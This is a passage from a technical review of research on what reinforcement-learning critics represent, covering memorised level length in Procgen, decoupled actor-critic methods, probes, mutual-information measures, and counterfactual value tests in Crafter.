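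The critic could still be getting its information about progress from something visible on the screen. It can learn, without memorising the level, that the value is higher when the goal is in view. But this should make the value jump late, when the goal comes into sight, rather than rise steadily from the first step. The agent trained on 10,000 levels could use the same visual cues, and its value curve was not straight. This comparison supports memorisation as the explanation, though the two agents also have different policies and therefore different true values on the same level.

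A critic that tracked only the distance covered and the average length of a level would also produce a rising line. The two Ninja openings count against this explanation, because the estimates differ even though the agent has covered no distance in either.

Raileanu and Fergus came closest to testing the role of the background directly. They collected 1,000 observations from 20 training levels, made ten copies of each with different backgrounds, and measured how much each network's features and outputs changed. Ideally they wouldn't change at all, because the background doesn't affect the game. In Ninja, Jumper and Climber, the value estimates of PPO trained on 200 levels changed more than the advantage predictions of Raileanu and Fergus's own agents. Part of this difference is expected, because advantages vary over a much narrower range than values. The results for the policies were inconclusive,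 because several Procgen actions do the same thing and switching between them looks like a change in behaviour.

The test shows that the background affects the estimate, but not that the background works as a record of length. To test that, one could paste the background of a 24-step level into a 50-step level and check whether the estimate moves towards the shorter level's value. A plot of estimated against actual remaining steps for all 200 levels could also help separate length from difficulty. Neither test needs new methods, but the published curves cover only one level per game.

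If the memorisation account is right, an observer can use such a critic to estimate the time left only on training levels. A new level's background may resemble that of a training level with a very different length, and the value curve would then follow the training level's length. Raileanu and Fergus argue that when the end of a new level is out of sight, an agent should not be able to predict its return from the opening view.

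### Keeping the clue out of the policy

Raileanu and Fergus were mainly concerned about the policy. In the usual PPO agent for image-based games, the actor and critic share most of their layers, so training the critic adds level-specific features to the actor's input. The actor may then learn to choose actions based on the background, and fail on levels where the same background calls for different actions.

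Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), gives the actor and the critic separate networks. Separation alone had worked badly in earlier experiments on a related algorithm. They attribute this to the sparse, noisy training signal that a policy gets from rewards alone, whereas the critic's error had given a shared network a denser signal for learning useful features. To replace that signal, they add a second output to the policy network that predicts the advantage of the chosen action. Its target is the generalized advantage estimate, computed from the separate critic.

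The advantage carries less information about level length than the value does. If the agent wastes one step in a Ninja level, it stays in place and its discounted future reward is multiplied by γ. The advantage of wasting the step is therefore γV − V, or −0.001·V when γ = 0.999. This is −0.0098 with 24 steps to go and −0.0095 with 50. The values differ by 0.25 and the advantages by about 0.0003, so a network that predicts advantages gains almost nothing by memorising how long the level is.

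The extended version, IDAAC (the I stands for invariant), goes further and penalises features that reveal the order of events. A second small network, the discriminator, receives the policy network's features for two observations from the same episode and outputs D, the probability that the first one came earlier. Its training rewards correct answers. The policy network's feature layers train against it, with the loss

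L_E = −½·ln D − ½·ln(1 − D)

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when D is one half and the discriminator can only guess. If the discriminator is 90% sure of an order, right or wrong, the loss is 1.20. Features that don't reveal which frame came first can't contain the number of remaining steps, because that number falls with every frame. The complete objective for the policy network is

J = J_π + α_s·S − α_a·L_A − α_i·L_E

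where J_π is PPO's usual objective, S rewards varied actions, L_A is the squared error of the advantage prediction, and the α's are weights. Raileanu and Fergus set α_a to 0.25 and α_i to only 0.001.

DAAC's value estimate still rose almost linearly over the episode, while its advantage prediction had no clear dependence on the step. The critic of a DAAC agent may therefore track time accurately on its training levels even though the policy was designed not to rely on that information, and an observer could learn little from a value curve about what the policy responds to.

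With PPO's score set to 100, IDAAC reached 163.7 on unseen Procgen levels, DAAC 162.3 and PPG 152.2. The standard deviations were about 6 points, so the 1.4 points IDAAC gained over DAAC by adding the discriminator are well within the noise. PPG (phasic policy gradient) is an earlier method that also separates the policy and value networks, but regularly trains the policy network to predict values. On the training levels, PPG scored 144.5 and IDAAC 132.2.

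The gains were also largest in games where memorised length is a poor explanation. IDAAC scored 18.5 against PPO's 3.7 in BigFish, where a fish grows by eating smaller ones, and 23.3 against 5.2 in Plunder, a game of firing at passing ships. The gains were smaller in Ninja (6.8 against 5.9) and Jumper (6.3 against 5.9). Climber, at 8.3 against 5.6, fits the memorised-length explanation better. Raileanu and Fergus expect the most benefit in games with a goal, a partial view and levels of varying length, but most of the improvement appeared elsewhere. They also acknowledge that they have no firm theoretical reason why predicting the advantage helps.

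Their ablations, versions of the method with one part changed, support the design. Test scores fell in most games when the method predicted the value instead of the advantage but kept the separate critic, and also when a single network predicted both the advantage and the value.

Later work has only partly confirmed the method. Moon and colleagues reran DAAC with one set of hyperparameters for all games, and it scored 136.7 against PPG's 160.3, reversing the original ranking. They state that the original results used a different setting for each game, although the appendix by Raileanu and Fergus lists a single one. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that separating the two networks improved PPO on both training and unseen levels, and that the separated agent outperformed a shared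 network with four times as many parameters. Adding advantage prediction, the replacement signal that Raileanu and Fergus thought necessary, made no noticeable difference. The separation therefore seems to be the robust part of the method.

PPG is hard to explain on their account, because it deliberately feeds value information into the policy network and still generalises well. Garcin and colleagues (2025) attribute this generalisation to PPG's large and varied batches, which let the policy network learn value information that holds across levels.

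### Value error and performance on new levels

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels of each game. In most games, agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels, but their critics had larger errors at the end of training. On a single fixed environment, one would expect better agents to have more accurate critics.

The correlation fits the memorisation account, but the number of training levels affects both quantities. Training on more levels prepares an agent better for new ones and also makes returns harder to predict, whether or not the critic's accuracy harms the policy. Data from six agents per game can't separate these effects.

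A more recent experiment varied the critic's information instead of the number of levels. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, trained PPO on 200 levels of each Procgen game and gave the critic, but not the actor, a label for the current level. The label is an arbitrary number with no information about the level's length or difficulty. In one design, the label selects a separate critic output for each level, which raised the average score on 600 unseen levels by 40.8% over an ordinary critic. In a second design, the label rescales and shifts the critic's features, which raised the average score by 21.2%. At least one of the two designs beat the ordinary critic in every game.

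If an ordinary critic could already identify all 200 levels from the image and had learned the value of each, the label would add little. The gain from adding it suggests that the critic identifies levels imperfectly, which is consistent with the classifier's result of identifying the level about half the time. The label might also speed up learning, since the critic no longer has to learn to distinguish the levels.

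The experiment also weakens the case for a link between value error and generalisation. In 11 of the 16 games, both designs with the label ended training with a lower critic error than the ordinary critic, and overall they played unseen levels better. An accurate, level-specific critic does not seem to harm generalisation when information about the level enters only through the critic.

The absolute scores need some care because they are lower than a random agent's. On unseen levels, the agents with and without the label all scored between 0.20 and 0.28 in Heist and between 0.53 and 0.80 in Miner, while *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports 3.15 and 1.17 for an agent that chooses its actions at random. Keshari's PPO agents scored 0.45 and 0.60 when they always took their most probable action, and 2.88 and 5.93 when they sampled actions from the policy,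 so the way Liu and colleagues chose test actions may explain their low scores. According to Keshari's audit, the released DAAC code samples its actions.

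## Measuring what a critic's hidden layers contain

If a critic has memorised the lengths of its training levels, its activations must differ between short and long levels. A value curve gives only indirect evidence of this, so researchers also examine the activations, usually with a linear probe or an estimate of mutual information.

### Probes and mutual information

To build a linear probe for remaining steps, a researcher records the activations h of one layer at many moments of play and labels each moment with y, the number of steps until the episode ended. The probe is a set of weights w and a constant b, fitted so that w·h + b comes as close as possible to y. The researcher then tests the probe on moments not used in the fitting. A common score is R², the fraction of the variation in y that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the probe does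 no better than always guessing the average.

Probes are usually linear because a larger network might compute the answer itself. If a layer merely copied the game's image, a large network trained on that layer could learn to estimate a level's length from the image, and its success would not be evidence that the critic had learned to estimate it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) controls for this by comparing probes of several sizes. However, a linear probe can miss information that a layer stores nonlinearly.

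Mutual information doesn't depend on a choice of probe. It measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

The entropy H measures how uncertain a quantity is. The mutual information between X and Y is zero if they are independent, and equals H(Y) if X determines Y. In the six-cell corridor, an agent that always moves right is equally likely to have 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 moves left, so the entropy of the remaining moves is ln 5, or 1.61. A layer that distinguishes all five cells has a mutual information of 1.61 with the remaining moves. If the camera image is the same in cells 2, 3 and 4, no layer can exceed 0.95. A layer that stored the cell number in a scrambled code would still have a mutual information of 1.61, although a linear probe might decode it poorly.

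A network without memory computes its layers from the image alone, so no layer can contain more information about the remaining time than the image does. Training can only change which parts of that information each layer keeps and how easy they are to decode.

Neither tool can tell whether the network uses what it contains. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested this directly. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes to predict the agent's coming moves, then edited the activations to change a probe's output and counted how often the agent's actions changed to match. The edit is the smallest one that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

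h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²)·max(0, α − h·p)

A probe for the direction the boxes would move had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 86.4, and edits made using it changed the agent's actions as intended in 49.3% of cases. A probe for which box the agent would move next had an F1 score of 74.2, but edits made using it worked in only 5.5% of cases. The activations contained the identity of the next box, but the agent's actions hardly depended on it, at least in the form the probe found.

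### What separate actors and critics retain

Garcin and colleagues, who found that PPO scores higher when its actor and critic have separate networks than when they share one, also measured what each network's features contain. They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and estimated four kinds of mutual information at the end of training. Z is the feature vector that feeds the final layers of the actor or the critic, Z′ is the same vector one step later, L is the level, A is the action taken between the two steps and V is the return. The table shows how each estimate changes when PPO's actor and critic have separate networks instead of a shared one.

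| Measure | What a high value makes possible | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(Z;L) | Identifying the training level | −20% | +35% |
| I(Z;V) | Predicting the return | +37% | +41% |
| I((Z,Z′);A) | Working out which action the agent took | +23% | −48% |
| I(Z;Z′) | Telling consecutive moments from unrelated ones | −96% | +324% |

V in this table is the discounted return that the agent collected from that step on, so it doesn't depend on the critic's accuracy. In a game with one reward at the goal, this return is a one-to-one function of the remaining steps on successful runs, so on those runs I(Z;V) would equal the mutual information between the features and the remaining episode length. But Garcin and colleagues average over all 16 games, and in games such as BigFish the return depends on many small rewards.

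The figures for level identity fit the memorisation account. A shared network's features retained 65.2% of the image's information about which level it came from. With separate networks, the critic's features retained 88.4% and the actor's 52.3%.

The rise in the actor's value information is more surprising, because nothing trains a separate PPO actor to predict values. Garcin and colleagues traced it to the data. The images the separated agent encountered were more informative about the return, and the actor's features retained about the same share of that information as before (90.1% against 89.3%). The critic's output is the baseline in the actor's updates, and they conclude that it biases the policy towards situations that help the critic learn. This bias generally went with worse scores. The critic's features retained 93.7%, only slightly more than the actor's, so value information in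 a policy network does not show that the network was trained to estimate values.

These shares are probably too high. The researchers estimated mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points, using 4,096 timesteps per measurement, or about 20 per level. They report that this method sometimes underestimates the information in large images, which inflates the share that appears to reach the features. They cap that share at 100%. They also report broadly the same results with other settings of the estimator.

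Their assembly line example shows why the two networks need different information. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each, earning a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or the line is empty. Levels differ in the type, number and order of the parts.

The best actor needs to distinguish only two situations, "accept" and "reject". For an agent that makes no mistakes, the value depends only on how many parts are left. With a reward of 1 per correct decision and γ = 0.99, it is 4.90 with five parts left and 3.94 with four. The best critic's features therefore encode only the number of parts left. An observer could read the remaining episode length from them exactly, but couldn't tell whether the current part is defective. A policy that received only these features would do best to reject everything,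 because accepting a defective part ends the episode.

The countdown also accounts for the direction of the largest changes in the table. "Five left" is always followed by "four left", so consecutive critic features predict each other, whereas a defective part reveals nothing about the next one. And since only long lines ever have eight parts left, a feature that represents "eight left" narrows down the level. The general relation is

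I(Z;L) = I(Z;V) − I(Z;V|L) + I(Z;L|V)

The first two terms on the right together are the level-specific value information. If the last term stays the same, storing more of this information makes the level easier to identify.

Garcin and colleagues connect level identity to performance with a theorem, which follows from an earlier result about policies. If no value is larger than D/2 in size, then

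return on training levels − return on all levels ≤ √(2D²·I(Z_A;L)/|L|)

where Z_A is the actor's feature vector and |L| is the number of training levels. In Ninja, where a level is worth 10 points, D is 20. If the actor's features identified each of 200 levels perfectly, the mutual information would be ln 200, or 5.3, and the bound would be 4.6 points. The actual gap for PPO in the runs by Raileanu and Fergus was about 1.4 points, so the bound is loose. A 20% cut in the actor's level information lowers it by about 11%. The critic's features don't appear in the formula at all, which agrees with the finding by Liu and colleagues that a critic with a level label can improve play on new levels.

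However, an actor can hold more level information and still play well. In PPG, which also trains the policy network to predict values, separating the networks raised the actor's share of level information from 70.0% to 75.5%, and PPG agents still outperformed PPO agents. But adding value information to the actor can hurt performance. When Garcin and colleagues gave PPO's actor an extra objective that arranges features by differences in value, its share of level information rose from 52.3% to 84.7%, and the objective generally lowered scores.

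### Searching a Pong agent for a value estimate

Mutual information can show that an actor's features are related to the return, but it doesn't locate a value estimate in them. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for one in a project they describe as an initial exploration in a post on the online forum LessWrong. They thought a policy network would probably need some internal representation of value to choose its actions. They trained PPO agents to play Pong against each other and mostly studied one agent with separate networks for the actor and critic.

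Their main probe used no reward labels. Pong is a zero-sum game, so a position worth 0.3 to one player is worth −0.3 to the other. They recorded every moment from both players' sides, s and s′, and trained a probe f to minimise

(f(s) + f(s′))² + α·[(1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²]

The first term is zero when the two outputs cancel. The second, with weight α, prevents the probe from returning 0 for every input. The method adapts contrast-consistent search, which is used to look for a language model's internal representation of whether a statement is true.

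In the late layers of the critic, and with some versions of the second term, the probe found directions that behaved like a value. In the policy network, it found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Changing α didn't help much. The loss formula favours the ball's position over a graded value estimate. "The ball is on my side" is +1 for one player and −1 for the other, which gives a loss of exactly zero at any α, while a value estimate of 0.3 and −0.3 has a loss of 0.98α.

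Probes trained with labels did find a value in the policy network. However, the labels came from a poor critic, whose estimates stayed mostly even until the ball had passed the agent. A probe that reproduces these estimates may only detect lost points. Supervised probes can do better with more informative labels. For example, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) replaces a separate critic with a linear probe on a language model's own hidden states.

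Dumas and colleagues say they never thoroughly tested the normalisation step they wrote to remove the two ball features. They also didn't examine their agents that had shared layers, or measure numerically how well the probes matched the real returns or the critic's output. One commenter suggested moving the paddle so that it misses the ball by increasing amounts, to see whether the probe's output falls accordingly, and the researchers agreed that this would be a good addition. The method also needs an opponent, and they ran out of time before trying single-player games, which include all of the Procgen games discussed so far.

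### Clocks inside and outside the network

Research on whether agents represent time is older than these probes. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) adapted a task from experiments with humans and monkeys. The agent can move its gaze around a screen. It sees two flashes, between 10 and 100 frames apart, and must then wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. It earns a reward if its wait is close enough to the interval.

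One version of the agent had an LSTM, a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next. It learned the task almost perfectly and reproduced intervals it had not trained on. Deverett and colleagues summarised the LSTM's 128 units by the single direction in which they varied most. Activity in that direction worked as a counter, rising steadily between the flashes and then falling back to its starting level once the same amount of time had passed.

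Another version of the agent had no memory. It also learned the task, but more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash it moved its gaze along a fixed path, and at the second flash it switched to another path that led to the target. The agent kept time by moving its gaze and using its position on the screen as a clock.

A probe would probably decode elapsed time from either network. In the memoryless agent, however, it would work only while the agent moved in its usual way, and would fail if someone shifted the agent's gaze.

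Deverett and colleagues also trained an agent whose LSTM kept its random initial weights, and this agent learned as well as the ordinary one. Random recurrent layers evidently preserve enough information about the past for the trained layers after them to recover the interval. A probe that succeeds on a trained critic may also succeed on an untrained copy, in which case training did not put the information there.

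The study measured elapsed time and did not examine the agents' value estimates. Later timing experiments are also about elapsed time. For example, agents in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) learn to mark intervals of two to five video frames, and those in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory* (2024) judge whether an interval was long or short.

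### Recovering the environment from Q-values

If an agent has trained on several goals, its value function's outputs can also contain more information than a single value curve suggests. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) starts from a maze with one reward at the goal, where the best value of a cell depends only on its distance from the goal. The Q-values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which cell the move leads to if several cells are at the same distance from the goal.

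For a goal g, the Bellman equation relates the Q-value of an action to the states that may follow:

Q(s, a, g) = E[ r(s′, g) + γ·V(s′, g) ]

P-learning, a method from Letcher and colleagues, keeps an agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a model P of the environment until the Bellman equation holds. P gives the probability of each next state s′ after each action. This reverses Q-learning, which adjusts Q to fit a fixed environment. P-learning needs the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward functions, but no further interaction with the environment.

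If the goal in the corridor is cell 3 and γ is 0.9, moving right from cell 1 has a Q-value of 0.9. This value fits either a move to cell 2 or a jump to cell 4, because both are next to the goal. The Q-value of the same move for a second goal, in cell 6, distinguishes the two. It is 0.656, which fits a move to cell 2, whereas a jump to cell 4 would give 0.81.

When moves have random outcomes, the method solves a system of linear equations. The matrix M has one row per goal and one column per state, and each entry is the reward for entering that state plus its discounted value. For each state and action, P-learning repeats the update

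P ← P − α·Mᵀ(M·P − Q)

If the goals provide enough equations, this converges to a single model, which is the true one if the Q-values are exact. If there are too few equations, part of the initial guess remains in the result. In a finite environment without randomness, one goal is enough for almost all reward functions. With randomness, the general guarantee requires as many goals as there are states.

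Learning values at more discount factors can't replace learning them for more goals. Letcher and colleagues prove that, for any number of states from four upwards, some environments have dynamics that remain ambiguous under a single reward function, even given the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor. Masset and colleagues' method can use many discount factors to recover when a reward will arrive, but not which states the agent will pass through on the way.

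In their experiments, far fewer goals were often enough. On Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, they trained agents on four target positions for the fingertip. The Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model performed nearly optimally on three new goals. One of these was to reach a joint velocity, although the original rewards had depended only on position. On MountainCar, in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, the models extracted from an agent trained on target positions and another trained on target velocities were almost the same, about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Across Reacher agents of different network sizes, the correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98.

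Poor Q-values can give a good model, plausibly because P-learning relies on the relationship between the values of neighbouring states, and small errors in that relationship can add up to a large error in the values themselves. If each one-step prediction is off by ε, the value can be off by as much as ε/(1−γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. An observer might therefore estimate the remaining steps better by running the agent's policy in the extracted model and counting them than by converting one inaccurate value into a number of steps.

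P-learning would not work for the Ninja critics because it requires Q-values, and a PPO critic estimates only a single V for each state. The results also don't cover partially observed environments, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested the method on very large finite environments.

### A probe for remaining steps

To test convincingly whether a critic's layers contain the remaining episode length, researchers should label each moment with the number of steps the agent actually took from there until the episode terminated. Runs cut short by a time limit have no such number, so researchers should leave them out or let them continue to their natural end. Failed and completed runs need separate analysis, because an agent has few steps left whether it is about to fall into a pit or finish the task.

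The data should then be split by level, because consecutive frames of one level look alike and a random split would put near-copies in both the fitting and test sets. In Procgen, Garcin and colleagues' earlier classifier could identify the level from the features about half the time. A probe could use the same differences to identify a level and reproduce the length it was fitted to, even if the critic had never represented length. Testing the probe on levels not used to fit it, including both levels the agent trained on and levels it has never played, would help distinguish this memorisation from length information in the critic and show whether that information extends to levels new to the agent.

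| Same levels, other frames | Agent's other training levels | Levels new to the agent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The probe recognises levels and recalls their lengths |
| Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate | The critic has memorised lengths and represents them in the same way across levels |
| Accurate | Accurate | Accurate | The image contains visible signs of progress or length |

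A probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline, because the step count alone can predict a good deal about the remaining episode length. With two equally common levels of 24 and 50 steps, the best guess from the step count is off by 13 steps until step 24 and exact afterwards, which gives an R² of 0.43 without using any activations. Other baselines should include a probe on the raw image, a probe on an untrained copy of the network and the implied steps calculated from the critic's output. If the probe beats the implied steps, the hidden layers contain information about time that can't be read from the output.

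Some of these precautions are already used for language-model agents. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) keeps all runs of a task on the same side of the split and compares its probes with a baseline that uses only the length of the run so far. It also repeats the analysis with random noise and shuffled labels to check that the probes then fail.

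A final step, following Taufeeque and colleagues, would be to edit the activations. If an edit adds ten steps to the probe's reading in a Ninja level with 24 steps to go, a critic that uses the number of remaining steps should lower its estimate by about 0.1. The same edit in the shared layers of an ordinary PPO agent would show whether the policy also responds.

No published study seems to have run this test on a critic. The closest is a probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on their Sokoban agent to predict the critic's output. The agent loses 0.1 per step and gets 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing. Depending on the layer, the probe had an R² of 97.7% to 99.7% when given the activations for the whole board, and 41.0% to 79.2% when given those for one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues think the whole-board probe probably counts the squares that the agent will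 step on, because that number almost fully determines the value and other probes can decode the agent's future path.

It is plausible that a critic's hidden layers encode the remaining episode length, but a probe that predicts the critic's value with a high R² doesn't establish this. The critic computes its value from these same activations, so a probe should be able to reproduce most of it whatever the activations represent. The value also combines time with progress, since one box still to be placed changes it as much as ten steps do, ignoring discounting. Comparing the probe's output with the number of steps the agent went on to take would test the claim directly.

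Counting an agent's predicted future squares to estimate the remaining steps may also work only over short distances. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found little evidence that an agent in a different environment represented its whole future path, as the Sokoban agent does, but probes could predict which squares it would leave within the next 16 steps. An observer could use such a probe to recognise the last few moves of an episode, but not to tell 50 remaining steps from 100.

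## Editing what the agent sees in Crafter

Researchers can also test what a critic's output depends on by changing one part of the agent's observation, keeping everything else fixed, and recording how the value estimate changes. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) uses such counterfactual edits to study the critic of a PPO agent that plays the survival game Crafter. They conclude that the critic contains an implicit model of the game's rules. Their data also help show whether the value estimate follows the time left, the agent's resources or its progress.

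### A game whose rewards run out

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduces Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Every episode takes place in a new random world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, and mountains that contain ores and lava. The player sees only the nearby cells, its inventory, and its levels of health, food, water and energy. Food, water and energy fall over time, and the player starts to lose health when any of them reaches zero or when monsters attack. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

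The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, drinking water and defeating a zombie. Each gives a reward of 1 the first time the player unlocks it in an episode and nothing after that. Many depend on earlier ones. For example, a player needs a wood pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. The player also loses 0.1 reward for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each point regained. The player starts with the maximum of nine health points, so the health rewards can never add up to more than zero over an episode.

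Naderi and colleagues trained their agent in Craftax-Classic, a much faster rewrite of Crafter that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built for large experiments and described in *Craftax*. Instead of an image, the agent receives a list of 1,345 numbers describing the visible map, the inventory and the player's levels, which makes it easy to edit one item exactly. The discount factor is 0.99. The agent has no memory, and its input includes no clock or list of achievements already earned. Every episode has a new map, so the critic also can't have memorised how long each level lasts, as the critics trained on 200 Ninja levels seem to have done.

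Naderi and colleagues froze the agent and let it play 10,000 episodes, or 9,436,937 steps. The median episode lasted 632 steps and the average 944, and only five episodes reached the time limit. The agent collected a diamond in 35.0% of episodes, while human experts collected one in 12% of the 100 games Hafner recorded.

### Ranking edited copies of one state

The test starts from a state that the agent encountered. The researchers make several copies of it that differ only in the features under study, such as whether a diamond is visible and whether the inventory contains an iron pickaxe. They use their knowledge of the game to decide which copy should have the highest value, or how the copies should rank. Then they run the frozen critic on every copy. The success rate is the share of states in which the critic's estimates match the expected ordering.

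This method compares several outputs, so it can test whether two features matter in combination, whereas attribution divides a single output among the features that produced it. But a success rate doesn't measure the size of an effect, because a critic passes whether its estimate for the right copy is higher by 0.001 or by 1.

| Edit | Expected ordering | States | Ordering held | Random estimates |
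|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap early and late inventories | The late inventory lowers the estimate in both the early and the late view | 10,000 pairs | 89.1% | 25% |
| Diamond and iron pickaxe, present or absent | Highest with both | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe, present or absent | Highest with both | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Plant ripe or unripe | Higher when ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
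| Water visible or not, at different water and health levels | Visible water adds most when both levels are low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
| Cow visible or not, at different food and health levels | A visible cow adds most when both levels are low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |

The last column gives the success rate expected if the estimates for the copies were unrelated random numbers. All the results are far above this rate. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than one percentage point either side, so the number of states is large enough.

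### The inventory as a sign of progress

Naderi and colleagues first plotted the critic's estimate over one episode. It started high, fell quickly as the agent earned achievements, and was near zero by about step 300, when the agent had earned almost every achievement except the diamond. The estimate rose briefly when the agent found a diamond at step 610, then dropped again.

This pattern is expected in theory when rewards run out, and it makes the estimate a poor indicator of remaining episode length. In the plotted episode, the estimate was about the same at step 320 as at step 590. The median episode lasts 632 steps, so the estimate is probably near zero for about half of a typical episode.

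The estimate tracks the rewards the agent can expect over the next few hundred steps, so it can also be near zero even when rewards remain. At step 300, the diamond was 310 steps away. Even if the agent had been certain to collect it, the discounted reward would have been only about 0.04.

Naderi and colleagues suspected that a critic without memory uses the inventory to estimate which rewards are left. Under the original game's rules, an agent that holds an iron pickaxe must have earned at least nine of the 22 achievements: collecting wood, stone, coal and iron, placing a table and a furnace, and making all three pickaxes. Tools never wear out, so the pickaxe stays in the inventory. The inventory isn't a complete record, because drinking, sleeping and fighting leave no trace in it.

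To test the idea, they took one observation a fifth of the way through each episode and another four fifths of the way through. They swapped the 12 inventory entries between the two and left health, food, water, energy, terrain and creatures unchanged. In 8,906 of the 10,000 pairs, the late inventory lowered the estimate in both observations. Excluding the 100 pairs that could not pass because their inventories were identical, the success rate is 90.0%.

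The critic's output clearly depends on the inventory, and in the expected direction. Naderi and colleagues also suggest that the inventory plays a dominant role. The swap doesn't test that, because both comparisons keep the view fixed and change only the inventory. If the inventory outweighs the view, an early inventory in a late view should have a higher value than a late inventory in an early view. The experiment produced both estimates, so they could be compared without new data.

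An agent with memory might rely less on the inventory display, since it could keep count of its achievements. *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents* (2022), which trained PPO agents on Crafter with and without that display, found that agents with memory outperformed memoryless ones.

### Diamonds, iron and plants

A visible diamond is useful only to an agent that can mine it. A critic that had only learned to associate diamonds with rewards would raise its estimate whenever one came into view. To test this, Naderi and colleagues took the state just before the agent first collected a diamond in each episode. They made four versions of each state, with and without the iron pickaxe and with and without the diamond, using stone in place of the missing diamond. They excluded 21 of the 3,504 states because the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe, so removing its pickaxe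 would let it expect two rewards instead of one. In 3,330 of the remaining 3,483 states, the version with both the diamond and the pickaxe had the highest estimate.

Naderi and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the critic has learned when a diamond is collectable. But a critic that treated the two features separately could also pass. Suppose it added 0.5 to its estimate whenever a diamond was visible and 0.3 whenever the agent had an iron pickaxe. The four copies would get 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. The copy with both would always come first, even though a visible diamond adds just as much to the estimate when the agent has no pickaxe.

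The inventory result makes such a critic less likely, since extra items usually lower the estimate, but Naderi and colleagues don't report the effect of the iron pickaxe alone. A better criterion would be that the diamond raises the estimate more with a pickaxe than without one:

V(diamond, pickaxe) − V(no diamond, pickaxe) > V(diamond, no pickaxe) − V(no diamond, no pickaxe)

The equivalent test for iron and the stone pickaxe succeeded in 5,757 of 6,567 states, after the researchers excluded 3,281 in which the agent could make another stone pickaxe. They note that the two experiments use different sets of states. Another plausible reason for the lower rate is that agents mine iron earlier in the episode, when many rewards are still to come. Removing a tool at that point makes the state look like an earlier stage with more reward left to earn, and this can outweigh the reward for the iron.

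The plant test changes a single cell, replacing the ripe plant in front of the agent with an unripe one. The agent earns a reward for eating a plant only when it is ripe. The estimate fell in 1,870 of 1,883 states, by 0.65 on average. An unripe plant still has some value because it may ripen later. In the original game, a plant takes about 300 steps to ripen, so at γ = 0.99 the reward for a newly planted one is worth about 0.05. A plant that is about to ripen is worth nearly 1, but the two look the same to the agent. The critic can at best learn an average over the possible waiting times, so here too we can't tell from its estimate how many steps remain.

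All these states come from one action before a success, so the diamond test covers only diamonds within immediate reach, as Naderi and colleagues acknowledge. The critic was trained on examples in which an agent with an iron pickaxe faces a diamond and receives a reward of 1 on the next step. It can learn this combination without predicting how the world will change. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the estimate depends on the right combination of features than that the critic has a world model.

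The researchers also repeated the tests on checkpoints saved during training. Success rates were noisy before the agent first earned the achievement and rose as it became good at earning it. This supports the view that the critic learns the ordering from the agent's own rewards.

### Water, food and health

The tests on water and food are the closest the study comes to asking whether the estimate reflects the agent's resources. For water, the researchers chose a state in each episode five steps before the agent drank, with water in view. They set health to 2 or 9 and the water level to 0 or 9, and either kept the visible water or replaced it with grass, which gave eight copies. The quantity of interest is the amount that visible water adds to the estimate:

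Δ(h, w) = V(h, w, water visible) − V(h, w, no water visible)

Here h is health and w is the water level. Δ(2, 0) should be positive and larger than Δ(2, 9), Δ(9, 0) and Δ(9, 9). The test compares these differences, so a critic that simply added a fixed bonus for visible water would fail it. The food test was the same except that the researchers removed visible cows.

| Comparison | Water | Food |
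|---|---|---|
| The resource raises the estimate at low health and a low level | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| It adds more at a low level than at a full one, with low health | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| It adds more at low health than at full health, with a low level | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| All conditions together | 82.3% | 83.2% |

The critic almost always assigns a higher value to water when the agent is thirsty and to food when it is hungry. Most of the failures occur when comparing low health with full health. The estimate therefore depends on the agent's resources, but its interaction with health is less consistent.

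Drinking and eating a cow also give a reward of 1 the first time in each episode. Because the researchers chose the first suitable state of each episode, part of the value that the critic assigns to water or a cow probably comes from this reward rather than better health. Repeating the test on later drinks and meals would help separate the two, though a critic without memory may still count a reward that the agent has already earned.

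### Why most episodes end in lava

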